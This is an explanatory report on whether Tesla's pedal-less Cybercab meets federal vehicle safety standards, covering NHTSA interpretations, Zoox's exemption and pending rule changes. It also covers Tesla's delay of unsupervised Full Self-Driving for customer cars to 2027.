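The leading precedent is NHTSA's *Google -- compiled response to 12 Nov 15 interp request* (2016), a letter answering Google's questions about a car it was developing without a steering wheel or pedals. Federal regulations defined the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", and Google's car would have no such occupant. Google suggested that NHTSA could treat the word "driver" as meaningless for this car and the provisions that use it as "simply inapplicable". Alternatively, NHTSA could count the software as the driver or, where a rule mentions the driver's position, use the left front seat.

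NHTSA treated the software as the driver. Its chief counsel at the time, Paul Hemmersbaugh, reasoned that when nobody on board can drive, "driver" should refer to "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, said NHTSA was wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Who's the driver of that Google car?* (2016). The group pointed to reports of how often humans had had to take control of self-driving test cars.

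If Tesla's software is the Cybercab's driver, rules that mention a driver still apply to the car. This often helps the manufacturer. For example, if a control must be within the driver's reach, the software can operate it electronically and passengers need no switch. But treating the software as the driver does not help Tesla when a standard requires a particular part.

The letter does not oblige NHTSA to treat the Cybercab the same way. The agency confined its answers to the car Google had described, which only software could control. Tesla's staff, by contrast, can drive a stuck Cybercab remotely. NHTSA told Google that the company might be able to show that some provisions were unnecessary for its design, although it had not yet done so. Tesla may have tried to show the same for the Cybercab in its confidential answer. Even for those provisions, NHTSA mostly suggested that Google seek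 an exemption while the agency considered changing the rule. Anthony Foxx, then the transportation secretary, said that "the burden remains on self-driving car manufacturers" to prove that their vehicles meet the standards.

NHTSA had also told Google that the company could not certify a car to a standard unless the agency had a way to check compliance. The agency's stability control test, for example, uses a machine to turn the steering wheel in a set pattern, which is impossible in a car without one. NHTSA (2020) withdrew the condition after deciding that it had misread the law. Since December 2020, a manufacturer has been able to certify a car without a steering wheel on the basis of simulations, engineering analysis or a different test, provided that it takes reasonable care and the car actually performs as the standard requires.

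The change helps Tesla considerably, because the lack of a test had been NHTSA's main objection to many of Google's requests. But NHTSA added that its new position "does not render any FMVSS inapplicable to ADS vehicles", meaning cars with automated driving systems. Tesla could reply that the sentence describes only the 2020 notice's effect, and that some standards had never applied to such cars. That reply is hard to reconcile with what NHTSA wrote about brake pedals in the same notice.

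### The foot brake

Standard 135 requires a foot control for the service brakes, the ordinary brakes that slow and stop a car. Google told NHTSA that its software would do all the braking and would stop the car as well as the standard demands. It also thought a pedal might be dangerous, since a passenger could use it to override the software. NHTSA agreed to treat the software as the driver but concluded that the car would not comply, because the software had no feet or hands to work a brake. Hemmersbaugh explained that an agency can use a letter of this kind to clarify a regulation but not to change clear wording.

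Other parts of Standard 135 are easier to meet. A car must either warn the driver when the brake linings wear out or let someone check them by eye, and NHTSA told Google that it could certify its car using the visual check.

In 2020 NHTSA used the brake pedal to show where its more relaxed approach stopped. Under that approach, if a standard mentions a pedal only in describing how to run a test, a manufacturer can find another way to show that the car would pass. Standard 135 describes such tests, but it also separately requires the foot control. NHTSA wrote that a manufacturer could not certify a car without a brake pedal as compliant and would need an exemption until the agency changed the rule.

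Rivers acknowledged that the Cybercab might have "something hidden we don't know about", but Tesla tells riders that the car has no brake pedal. Tesla is more likely to argue that the rule requires a foot control so that a driver can brake, and that passengers in a driverless car are not driving. That is a good reason to change the rule, and NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving, according to The Next Web. But NHTSA would not need to drop the requirement if it did not already apply to them.

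Axios sees Tesla as betting that either its reading of the rules will be upheld or the federal government will change them before the disagreement matters. When NHTSA announced the investigation, it said "existing standards remain in force" until it finishes the new ones. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency supports automated vehicles but has to "ensure that all of our laws are followed".

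A car must satisfy every section of every applicable standard, so the missing brake pedal could make the Cybercab noncompliant even if Tesla is right about the mirrors, displays and wipers.

Rob Grant, a former executive at Lyft and the self-driving companies Cruise and Aurora, thinks NHTSA has made Tesla's task easier. In Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), he cited the agency's reasoning for granting Zoox an exemption that summer. NHTSA had considered whether the vehicle performed as well as one that met the standards, for example in stopping distance, and not the overall safety of the self-driving technology. Grant said this "helps them toward self-certification", since Tesla would not have to defend its camera-only system. He is probably right about the cameras. But Zoox had asked NHTSA to excuse its vehicle from rules it did not meet, while Tesla says it needs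 no exemption. Without one, a good stopping distance does not excuse Tesla from the requirement for a pedal.

### Mirrors, displays and wipers

Standard 111 requires mirrors inside and outside the car, and an image of the area behind it. The driver's-side mirror must show the road from 10.7 meters behind the driver's eyes to the horizon. In 2016 NHTSA agreed that Google's software could receive this information instead of a human driver, but the agency had no test for whether the software could detect enough.

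Since 2020 Tesla has been able to rely on its own evidence, but it still has to explain why a camera should count where the standard requires a mirror. The Cybercab has cameras on its front fenders and above its rear license plate. The standard measures the view from the driver's eyes, so Tesla also has to find another point to measure from. NHTSA warned Google that a bumper camera and an interior mirror might not cover the same area. The agency accepted that some of these provisions might be unnecessary for safety in a driverless car, but said Google had not shown this.

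Tesla has a stronger case under Standard 101, which covers controls and displays. The standard mostly governs their location, labeling and lighting, while other standards determine which warning lights a car needs. It also requires that the driver be able to operate the controls and see the warning lights. NHTSA agreed that Google's software could be the driver for both purposes, and again objected only that the agency could not test for compliance. Tesla can therefore accept that the standard applies and certify that the Cybercab meets it, with the software working the controls.

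Whether a driverless car complies can depend on small differences in a rule's wording. Standard 114 requires that the brake "be depressed" before a car shifts out of park, and NHTSA agreed that a human foot need not do this. Standard 108, which covers lighting, requires turn signals that cancel themselves when the steering wheel turns back, but it also requires a "manually operated control" for canceling them. Google's system canceled the signals based on the position of the steering rack, which turns the wheels. NHTSA thought this met the rule's intent but would not treat the car as compliant because it had no manual control.

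NHTSA also agreed with Google that no standard expressly requires a steering wheel, so the Cybercab's lack of one may be less of a legal problem than its missing pedal.

Treating software as the driver makes it harder to comply with the wiper standard. Standard 104 requires wipers and sets how much of the windshield they must clear, using a reference line that can run through the center of the driver's seat. Software has no seat, so NHTSA told Google that the company could not certify its car to that provision as written. The agency had let Google treat the left side of the car as the driver's side for labels and door pillars, but it did not do so for wipers. It said a car that no human can drive might not need wipers at all, and left that question for a future rule.

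The case for dropping wipers may be weaker for the Cybercab because it depends on cameras that need a clear view in the rain, including two at the top of the windshield. *NHTSA Presses Tesla* (Scott, 2026) lists the driver-related rules that NHTSA raised in its September order, and wipers are not among them. The agency may consider wipers a lesser problem, or Tesla may have fitted ones that comply.

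### The 2022 rule on crash protection

NHTSA has already adapted one group of standards, those for crash protection, to cars without manual controls. Its *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022) amended these standards, which used terms such as "driver's seat" and "steering wheel". The agency wanted people in these cars to get the same protection as people in any other car. For instance, the left front seat in such a car counts as a passenger seat, and the manufacturer has to meet the crash requirements for the right front seat on both sides.

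According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, NHTSA said that two standards on injuries from the steering wheel and column do not apply to vehicles without steering controls, and that only a vehicle with manual driving controls needs a driver's seat.

NHTSA's cost estimate suggests that the old requirements did apply to cars designed without manual controls. The agency calculated that its amendments would save manufacturers about $995 a vehicle because they would no longer have to install redundant manual controls to comply. That saving makes sense only if they had needed to install them before. Tesla could cite the amendments as evidence that NHTSA accepts its logic, since a rule about steering columns protects nobody in a car that has none. It could also argue that NHTSA described the amendments as clarifying the standards, which might mean that the old requirements had never applied to such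 cars.

NHTSA also made these changes through a formal process, proposing them in March 2020, receiving 45 relevant comments and publishing the final rule two years later. If Tesla decided for itself that the brake and mirror requirements no longer applied, it did so without that process. The 2022 rule does not settle whether those requirements apply to Tesla, because NHTSA limited it to crash protection and left controls and displays to a separate rulemaking. General Motors, which supported the changes, expected them to reduce but "not completely eliminate" the need for exemptions and further interpretations.

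### Whether a human could plug in controls

NHTSA said the Cybercab lacks "permanently attached" controls. That wording leaves open the possibility that someone could plug in a steering wheel and pedals and drive it, which is technically plausible because Tesla's staff already steer stuck Cybercabs over a data link.

The legal effect would depend on what Tesla used the controls for. In 2020 NHTSA accepted "testing performed with alternative ways of controlling the vehicle" as a possible basis for certification. Tesla could therefore attach a steering wheel for the stability test and then remove it. Since no standard expressly requires the wheel, removing it should not make the car noncompliant.

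If Tesla relied on a plug-in brake pedal to meet Standard 135, the pedal was required equipment. Removing it would conflict with the ban on disabling such equipment and leave the car without the foot control that the standard requires.

Tesla might do better to supply every Cybercab with a pedal that stays in the car. But if a human could then drive it, Tesla could no longer argue that the car has no human driver. NHTSA's 2022 rule called vehicles "dual-mode" if they were designed to make complete trips either with a conventional driver or without one. It required manufacturers to protect a person behind the controls of such a vehicle as they protect drivers today, so Tesla might have to meet crash standards that don't apply to a car without controls. A controller for moving cars around a depot probably would not make the Cybercab dual-mode, because nobody would use it for complete trips.

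Tesla could tell NHTSA that the brake rule does not apply and, if that fails, that a temporary pedal satisfies it. Lawyers often make fallback arguments like this, but the more easily a human can drive the Cybercab with the pedal attached, the weaker the claim that rules for human drivers are irrelevant to it.

The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, told NHTSA in its comments on the 2022 rule that manual controls were essential for dangerous situations that driverless cars would encounter, though they "might be deployable only as needed". It wanted NHTSA to keep requiring them until manufacturers had proved that the cars were at least as safe without them.

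### What Tesla had reason to know

Even if the Cybercab fails a standard, Tesla broke the separate ban on false certification only if, using reasonable care, it had reason to know that the certificate was wrong.

Tesla has some points in its favor. According to Axios, Moravy said on the summer earnings call that he would not describe Tesla and NHTSA as "in lockstep" but felt the company had "a partner there". If Tesla had explained its reasoning to the agency for years, that would be some evidence of care. NHTSA's earlier dispute with Zoox also ended without a definitive ruling on the argument.

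But NHTSA had published its view of cars without brake pedals in 2016 and again in 2020, under presidents of different parties. Both documents were available long before Tesla built the first Cybercab, so the company can hardly say that it was unaware of the problem. It would need to show that it knew NHTSA's position and had good reasons to disagree. NHTSA has also noted that it may expect less of a small manufacturer, but Tesla is a large one.

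Those reasons might protect Tesla from civil penalties, but NHTSA's longstanding position is that reasonable care does not excuse a manufacturer from a recall.

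## Exemptions and new rules as other ways to make the car legal

Tesla maintains that the Cybercab meets existing federal standards. If Tesla is wrong, NHTSA could exempt the car from the standards it fails, or either NHTSA or Congress could change the rules. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also certified a car without pedals and now operates under an exemption.

### What an exemption requires

A manufacturer that wants an exemption must tell NHTSA which parts of which standards its car does not meet, and apply on one of the four grounds listed in NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*. Only a company that built fewer than 10,000 vehicles in its latest year can claim "substantial economic hardship", and Tesla is far too big to qualify. The other three grounds are open to any manufacturer: developing or testing a new safety feature, developing or testing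 a low-emission vehicle, and selling or operating a car that is at least as safe overall as one that complies. Because the Cybercab is electric, Tesla could try the low-emission ground, which requires only that the exemption not lower the car's safety unreasonably. NHTSA must also find that any exemption is consistent with the public interest.

NHTSA publishes the application, takes public comments, and then publishes its decision with reasons. A company of Tesla's size can build exempted cars for up to two years and then apply to renew. NHTSA can end an exemption early if it is no longer in the public interest or if the company obtained it with misleading information.

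NHTSA can also attach conditions to an exemption, and these bind each car for its whole life. It used to do this rarely, and the conditions stayed fixed. According to the agency's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), since June 2025 it has been able to put the details in an "operational authorization" that it can revise as the software improves or safety problems appear. A taxi company can adapt to such revisions fairly easily, but someone who buys a car for private use might not expect NHTSA to change where it may drive after the sale.

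An exemption would limit Tesla to 2,500 vehicles a year, whichever ground it applied on. At its rated capacity, Tesla's Texas plant would build that many Cybercabs in just over a week. Over two years, Tesla could use only about 2% of the plant's capacity, and it would have to recover the cost of the factory and its tooling from very few $30,000 cars. But the limit would not have restricted Tesla in 2026, when it had about 1,000 Cybercabs and planned to sell "a few".

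Applying for an exemption would also be awkward for Tesla, because the company would have to list where the Cybercab departs from standards it has certified the car to meet. Zoox was in the same position.

### Zoox's certification and how the dispute ended

Zoox's vehicle has two rows of seats facing each other and can drive in either direction. Zoox certified it on June 30, 2022. NHTSA sent Zoox a Special Order that September and received an answer in November. In March 2023, the agency opened an audit query into whether Zoox had based its certification on its own test procedures or on a decision that some standards did not apply (NHTSA, 2023). The agency raised the second issue with Tesla in 2026, but it moved faster, opening the audit query before it sent the Special Order.

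NHTSA inspected two of Zoox's vehicles and sent the company its report in December 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) says the report listed "apparent noncompliances" with eight safety rules. The parts missing from the vehicles included a brake pedal and rearview mirrors.

A separate law lets NHTSA exempt vehicles for research and demonstrations. The agency granted these exemptions only to imports until April 2025, when it made vehicles built in the United States eligible too. Zoox applied on June 5. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), the company still defended its certification as resting on "a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. It suggested that NHTSA could settle the matter by reinterpreting the rules, but acknowledged that the agency considered an exemption the only way. This is bad news for Tesla, because NHTSA took that position under the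 same administration that is now rewriting the rules.

NHTSA granted Zoox the demonstration exemption on August 4, 2025, with 28 conditions. In its letter, NHTSA (2025) barred the company from selling the vehicles or keeping fares. Zoox could run no more than 50 vehicles at a time until it had reported on a month of driving. It could not run any in heavy rain or in winds above 25 miles an hour. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty whenever the vehicles ran. Zoox also had to cover or remove any statement that the vehicles met all applicable standards.

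The agency closed the audit query the same day. In its closing summary, NHTSA (2025) mentioned no final finding of a violation, no fine and no recall. Zoox had kept its vehicles on public roads during the investigation, so it faced little punishment for self-certifying. But it had to give up the certification and still could not charge passengers.

### The 2026 exemption

On August 22, 2025, Zoox applied to NHTSA for a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, mirrors, wipers and lighting. It argued that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met those standards in full. The application drew 120 public comments, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026). TTD (2026), which represents transport unions, objected and asked NHTSA to reject the petition for lack of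 verifiable safety information or, failing that, to require Zoox to keep operational control of its vehicles at all times.

NHTSA granted Zoox the exemption from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox had only 105 vehicles at the time. It may not sell the vehicles to the public, must keep all its remote operators in the United States, must publish maps of where it operates, and must report crashes and inappropriate stops (Reuters, in Carrier Management, 2026). Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, said the agency could "pull the exemption if we see major safety issues".

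Zoox needed state permission in addition to the federal exemption. Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* reported that Zoox could begin taking fares in that city, but according to InsideEVs, it still needed permits from two state agencies in California.

On the terms NHTSA gave Zoox, Tesla could run its own Cybercab taxis but could not sell the car to the people it invited in November. The law allows a manufacturer to sell exempted vehicles, so NHTSA could give Tesla different terms. The ban on sales suited Zoox, which had told NHTSA it could resolve any safety concern quickly because it would keep direct control of its fleet. Tesla could promise to update or disable the software in a customer's Cybercab, but it would not have the car in its own depot.

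An application can also fail or take too long. Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors, sought an exemption for its Origin shuttle but never received one. Transport Topics noted that General Motors stopped work on the Origin in 2024, partly because of uncertainty over its missing controls. NHTSA has since tried to speed up the process. Zoox waited a little over 11 months for an answer. If Tesla applied in December 2026 and waited as long, it would have an answer in about November 2027.

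### Whether the Zoox decision helped Tesla

Axios argued in the summer that the fine print of the decision should make Tesla "even more confident that it can skip the red tape". NHTSA had written that it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" from driving software when deciding on an exemption.

Five weeks later, NHTSA opened its investigation of the Cybercab and told Tesla in the Special Order that such cars still need an exemption. Axios was right that Tesla would not apply for one, but NHTSA clearly did not think it had excused Tesla from doing so. The fine print was about driving software, not the parts a car must have.

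The decision probably gave Tesla another reason not to apply. NHTSA could not hold Zoox's software to a higher standard when deciding whether to grant the exemption, but it could restrict how Zoox used the vehicles afterwards. Morrison told Reuters that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately". Because Tesla certified the Cybercab itself, it did not need federal operational authorization to take the car to Dallas and did not have to accept a ban on selling it. If its certification stands, Tesla will have more freedom than Zoox.

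### The rules NHTSA is rewriting

In September, NHTSA said it had begun eight rulemakings over the past year. They would change the standards for every manufacturer, with no yearly limit on the number of vehicles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* names eleven standards, some of which the agency is changing together. The table shows the agency's progress by the end of July 2026.

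| Standard | Change for cars without manual controls | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 102, gear selection | No display of the selected gear | Proposed March 16 |
| 103 and 104, defrosting and wipers | Standards no longer cover these cars | Proposed March 16 |
| 110, tire information | Label goes on the left side if there is no driver's side | Proposed April 1 |
| 135, brakes | No hand or foot control for the brakes | Proposed June 26 |
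| 101, controls and displays | No proposal yet | Planned |
| 108, lighting | No proposal yet | Planned |
| 111, mirrors and rear display | No proposal yet | Planned |
| 126, stability control | No proposal yet | Planned |
| 201 and 208, sun visors and warning labels | No proposal yet | Planned |

The brake proposal matters most to Tesla. It would drop the requirement for a brake control in cars "designed never to be operated by a human", as NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* describes them. These cars would have to stop within the same distances as any other, but manufacturers would test them without pressing a pedal. The brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), because NHTSA thinks passengers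 need the information. A driverless car that keeps manual controls would still need a brake control, so Tesla would do better under this rule if nobody could plug a pedal into the Cybercab. (The Cybercab's missing accelerator needs no new rule. NHTSA confirmed to Commercial Carrier Journal's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement* that the standards don't require one.)

A proposal has no legal force until NHTSA turns it into a final rule. The agency sent the brake proposal to the White House for review in early May (Chemical Facility Security News, *NHTSA Sends FMVSS Update for ADS NPRM to OMB*, 2026) and published it on June 26. The public had until July 27 to comment, and NHTSA then allowed another 30 days at a law firm's request. The agency next has to consider the comments and write the final rule, which would normally go back to the White House before publication.

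NHTSA said in September that it looked forward to finishing the rules "in the coming months", but gave no dates. That may be optimistic, since its 2022 rule on crash protection took two years from proposal to publication. Tesla would also need more than the brake rule. Under NHTSA's interpretation in the Google letter, a car without manual controls could also fail the mirror and lighting standards, and the agency had not yet proposed its changes to those by the end of July.

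The agency is separately working on the first federal standards for how well driving software must perform. Morrison expects these by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029. They could be a new obstacle for Tesla, since a car no longer required to have a pedal would still have to meet them.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could raise the limit on exemptions or change the underlying law. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in February 2026, would set safety standards for driverless cars, override state laws on them and let manufacturers leave out manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House panel advanced it 12 to 11 on February 10. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her support and voted no, but she still expected a bipartisan law, according to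 Smart Cities Dive (2026).

A separate draft by Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would raise the yearly limit from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles and allow five-year exemptions. These figures come from AlgeriaTech News' *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*, which wrongly gives the current maximum as one year, so they may also be wrong. A limit of 90,000 would cover nearly three-quarters of the Texas plant's rated capacity and might make an exemption worthwhile for Tesla.

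Neither measure looked close to becoming law. In June, Holland & Knight (2026) considered it uncertain whether Guthrie's committee would agree on the pending bills. PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood* listed the SELF DRIVE Act as still in committee in mid-August. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills it has not passed by then will lapse. In May, the House transportation committee advanced a bill with federal rules for driverless commercial vehicles, but it covers vehicles such as heavy trucks, not two-seat taxis.

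### Whether a new rule would fix an old certificate

A new rule probably would not make the existing Cybercabs compliant. The label on an American car certifies that the car met the standards in effect on the date it was manufactured. If the brake standard required a pedal when Tesla built a Cybercab, dropping the requirement in 2027 would not make that car's certification true.

NHTSA has proposed applying the wiper and defrosting changes only to vehicles built at least 180 days after it publishes the final rule. If it gave the brake rule the same delay and published it in January 2027, the rule would cover Cybercabs built from about July. NHTSA could let manufacturers use the rule sooner, as it did with the 2022 crash-protection rule, but it is unclear whether that would help cars Tesla had already built.

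NHTSA has said that its proposed brake rule "removes requirements" for brake controls, which implies that those requirements apply now. This weakens the argument Tesla might make that the new rule only clarifies what the old one meant, though NHTSA has also written that its changes would "clarify definitions".

An exemption could do more for the older cars than the new rules could. Until July 2026, NHTSA's regulations limited exemptions to vehicles built on or after the date the exemption took effect. An interim rule, which took effect immediately, now lets NHTSA exempt vehicles already built. Tesla could seek an exemption for its existing Cybercabs and wait for the new rules to cover later ones. A fleet of about 1,000 would fit under the yearly limit, but Tesla would have to keep production low until the new rules took effect. It might also have to accept a ban on private sales.

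An exemption would not show that Tesla had been right to certify the car, and NHTSA could in principle still seek penalties for earlier sales. After a rule change, though, the agency would have less reason to make Tesla recall cars for lacking a pedal that new cars no longer needed.

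## Unsupervised driving and its delay to 2027 for customer cars

The Model Y has a brake pedal, so the dispute over brake pedals does not affect it. Its owners still have to watch the road while Tesla's software drives, and on the October 21 call Tesla again delayed lifting that requirement. It now aims to do so for the first customer cars in the second quarter of 2027.

### What Tesla said in October

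Shareholders had asked when to expect unsupervised FSD in customer cars, and Elluswamy answered, "Somewhere around Q2 next year," according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). In a condensed Chinese transcript published in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), he gives two conditions. Customers first need version 15 of FSD, which would give them the software the taxis use. He expected to release it soon. Their cars then have to connect to Tesla's service-area boundaries and fleet management system. After that, the first of them could join the robotaxi fleet.

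When asked the same question in April, Musk had said, "I'm just guessing here, but probably in the fourth quarter," according to Tesla's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Three weeks into that quarter, Tesla pushed the target back by about six months.

Tesla also seems to be offering less. In April, Musk described releasing unsupervised driving to customers gradually, as Tesla confirmed each area was safe. Elluswamy described customers' cars joining a taxi fleet. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) contrasted this with what Musk has marketed since 2016, a car that takes its sleeping owner anywhere. It is unclear whether owners could also make private trips inside a service area or only lend their cars out to carry strangers. *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (Mehrotra, 2026) noted that Tesla had not said what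 owners would earn or how insurance would work.

Version 15 does not fully explain the delay. In April, Musk already expected version 15 by the end of 2026 or early 2027, and he called version 14.3 "the last piece of the puzzle" for unsupervised driving. If version 14.3 was good enough for a fourth-quarter release, Tesla later decided it wanted something better. The fleet connection is extra work that Tesla has to do because it chose to start with its taxi network.

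### Earlier targets

Tesla and Musk have been giving dates for about a decade:

- Late 2016: Tesla launched FSD with a staged video and claimed that it only had to validate the software, according to Fortune (2025). Musk promised full autonomy by 2018. Tesla did not deliver it.
- 2019: Musk predicted a million robotaxis by 2020. Tesla had none that year.
- October 2024: Musk expected unsupervised driving in the Model 3 and Model Y in Texas and California in 2025. Customers still had to watch the road when that year ended.
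- July 2025: Musk projected that unsupervised FSD would be available to about half the US population by the end of the year, according to Tesla (2025). At that point the robotaxi service covered only part of Austin, Electrek (2026) wrote.
- January 2026: Musk said Tesla needed 10 billion miles of data. In April, Elluswamy expected customers to pass that total within weeks.
- April 2026: Musk guessed the fourth quarter of 2026. Tesla replaced that date in October.

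The 2018 promise and the January condition come from Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas — again* (2026). Tesla probably met the January condition. If customers passed 10 billion miles in the spring, as Elluswamy expected, a shortage of data did not keep unsupervised driving out of their cars that autumn.

### Why the software can drive a taxi but not yet a customer's car

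Tesla's taxis are ordinary Model Ys. Musk called them "unmodified" in 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that any Tesla with the company's fourth-generation computer could in principle do the same job. The taxis get new software earlier than customers' cars. They were running early builds of version 15 in July, according to Tesla (2026), while customers were still on version 14.3 in late August. The main difference is that Tesla decides where and when a taxi drives, while an owner expects to go anywhere at any hour.

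The service areas are small. Lambert describes Tesla's Miami zone as mostly West Miami and a strip toward two neighboring suburbs. Inside the zones, he writes, the taxis keep to slower roads, largely stay off highways and avoid the harder parts of town. Before Tesla expands, its test drivers cover the roads, and the company examines each intervention and simulates what the car would have done without it. Tesla can do this for a few neighborhoods much sooner than for every road its customers use.

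Tesla also chooses the hours its taxis run. In August it moved the end of service from 2 a.m. to 10 p.m. (AI唱反调, 2026, *特斯拉Robotaxi下月冲24小时*). Tesla gave no reason, but Elluswamy said in September that the next part of version 15 would make round-the-clock service possible, which suggests that the software still had trouble at night. An owner can take a supervised car home at midnight because the owner is there to correct it.

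Customers' cars also far outnumber the taxis, so a rare software mistake would happen more often among them. The taxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September, while customers had driven close to 10 billion miles with FSD by late April. A dangerous mistake that the software makes once in 2 million miles might have happened once in the taxis' history, but about 5,000 times in customers' cars, where a driver had the chance to prevent a crash. Musk calls the work of removing such rare failures the "march of nines", after the extra nines in a figure like 99.9999% reliability. A good record in a small taxi fleet cannot show that Tesla has removed enough of these failures for customers to stop watching the road.

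These limits are mainly technical. Tesla could lift them by improving the software and proving that it works in more places.

### Hardware, cleaning and getting unstuck

Older Tesla customer cars with the company's third-generation computer, Hardware 3, cannot run unsupervised FSD. Musk said in April that Hardware 3 has one-eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor, Hardware 4, also called AI4. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a computer moves data between its memory and its processor, and Tesla's driving software needs a lot of it.

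Hardware 4 may be enough for unsupervised driving. Version 15 has about 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, ten times as many as version 14, according to AI唱反调. Musk said it would run on Hardware 4, and the taxis give some support for this, since they were already using early builds. But those builds contained only about 40% of the planned improvements, and the taxis drove on routes that Tesla had chosen. Electrek (2025) reported that the next computer, AI5, will not be available in large enough numbers for Tesla's car production lines until mid-2027. Musk has since said that cars do not need it immediately.

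The software depends on cameras, so cleaning matters. On the April call, a Tesla executive said that FSD would not be available in a car if residue obscured its cameras' view. Musk added that the owner then had to clean the inside of the windshield. A taxi company can inspect and clean its cars every day, whereas many owners will not notice a film on the glass until the software fails to start. The difference is mostly operational, and Tesla could reduce it by making cars that detect the problem early or by paying someone to clean them.

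Electrek wrote in April that the rides Tesla called unsupervised often had someone supervising them from outside the car. Musk told analysts that month that cars getting stuck limited the service more than safety did. Some had gotten stuck at railroad tracks. Others had circled a block repeatedly, trying to turn onto a road that was under construction. A line of them had waited in Austin behind a bus that a Waymo had hit.

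An owner who is awake in a Model Y can take the wheel in any of these situations. If the owner is asleep or has sent the car out empty, Tesla needs someone to help remotely, which requires a data connection. Musk said in July that parts of Silicon Valley have no cell coverage and that Tesla was adding Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to the Cybercab. Tesla can check the coverage in a taxi zone beforehand, but to support customers everywhere it would need either better connections and many more staff, or software that gets stuck much less often.

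### Legal responsibility and permission

When a supervised Tesla runs a red light, the owner is the driver and is normally held responsible. People have still sued Tesla over its driving software for years, but the company can argue that the driver should have braked. It can't make that argument when one of its own taxis crashes with nobody driving, and it would probably face most of the claims itself.

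A customer's car in Tesla's fleet falls somewhere between the two. The customer owns it and may have neglected the tires, while Tesla's software drives it and Tesla sends it to passengers. If the car injures someone, state law and Tesla's contract with the owner would largely determine who pays. The missing insurance terms matter so much because an owner cannot sensibly lend out a car without knowing this.

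Tesla also needs permission to run cars without drivers, and the rules vary by state. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every Tesla taxi still has a human driver. Lambert attributes this to Tesla's reluctance to give California's Department of Motor Vehicles the data it requires from more automated services. If he is right, a Tesla owner in San Francisco could still have to watch the road after the car is technically ready to drive unsupervised, partly because of that reluctance.

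Moravy told analysts in July that Tesla was expanding city by city partly to satisfy local requirements, because no federal framework covered the service. Regulation does not explain the whole delay, because Tesla already runs driverless Model Ys in Texas and Florida, and Tesla itself had to meet both of Elluswamy's conditions.

### The business Tesla already has

Tesla makes money from FSD while owners supervise it. The company had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, up 67% from a year earlier, according to 苏.

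Vaibhav Taneja, Tesla's chief financial officer, told analysts that the company had more than 1.7 million paying FSD users and that subscribers made up half of them for the first time, according to 东方财富网's *特斯拉财报会* (2026). Calling the headline figure "subscriptions" is slightly misleading, because it seems to include people who bought the software outright. If so, roughly 870,000 customers subscribed and a similar number had bought it outright.

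Sales of the supervised product have grown quickly despite the missed dates. About 55% of the cars Tesla delivered in North America in the second quarter had an FSD subscription at delivery, and more than 75% did in the third. Many of these buyers presumably want software that does most of the driving, even if they have to watch it. In late October, the car rental platform Turo began letting Americans book Teslas with FSD Supervised. *Tesla turns to car rental platform Turo for Full Self-Driving test drives* (Lambert, 2026) describes this as a new way for Tesla to find subscribers and notes that Musk's pay package is tied to FSD subscriptions.

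Tesla therefore has less commercial reason to hurry than its promises suggest. It can collect the monthly fee now and leave most of the responsibility for a crash with the driver. Unsupervised driving could earn Tesla more but would also bring new costs.

### What the delay means for owners

The delay is harder on people who paid in advance than on subscribers, who can cancel. Many of those who prepaid did so for a car that would eventually drive unsupervised, and they have only the supervised version.

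Owners with Hardware 4 have to wait until at least the spring of 2027. Even then, the first release will help them only if they live near a service area and are willing to put their cars in Tesla's fleet. Tesla has given no date for unsupervised trips everywhere else. (The limits bear even harder on a private Cybercab, which Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, argued its buyer would be unable to use.)

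Owners with Hardware 3 are worse off. Some had paid up to $10,000 for FSD, according to The Driven (2026). In April, Musk offered them a discounted trade-in for a newer car, or a replacement computer and cameras. He said Tesla would have to set up "micro-factories" in large cities to replace the parts because its service centers would be too slow.

By July he was less definite. He said upgrading the older cars would make financial sense "at some point", and that he now wanted to give them either an improved version of the Hardware 4 computer or AI5, both of which he expected around the middle of 2027. If Tesla keeps to that plan, it is unlikely to begin the upgrades before the first Hardware 4 owners are due to get unsupervised driving, and it would then have a very large number of cars to upgrade.

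In October, shareholders asked when Hardware 3 owners would learn whether the upgrade would be free. The question ranked fifth by the number of shares behind it, but Lambert reported that Tesla skipped it and answered lower-ranked ones. Tesla may still be working out the cost, but people who bought the software years ago could reasonably expect at least to hear when it will decide.

### Whether the date will slip again

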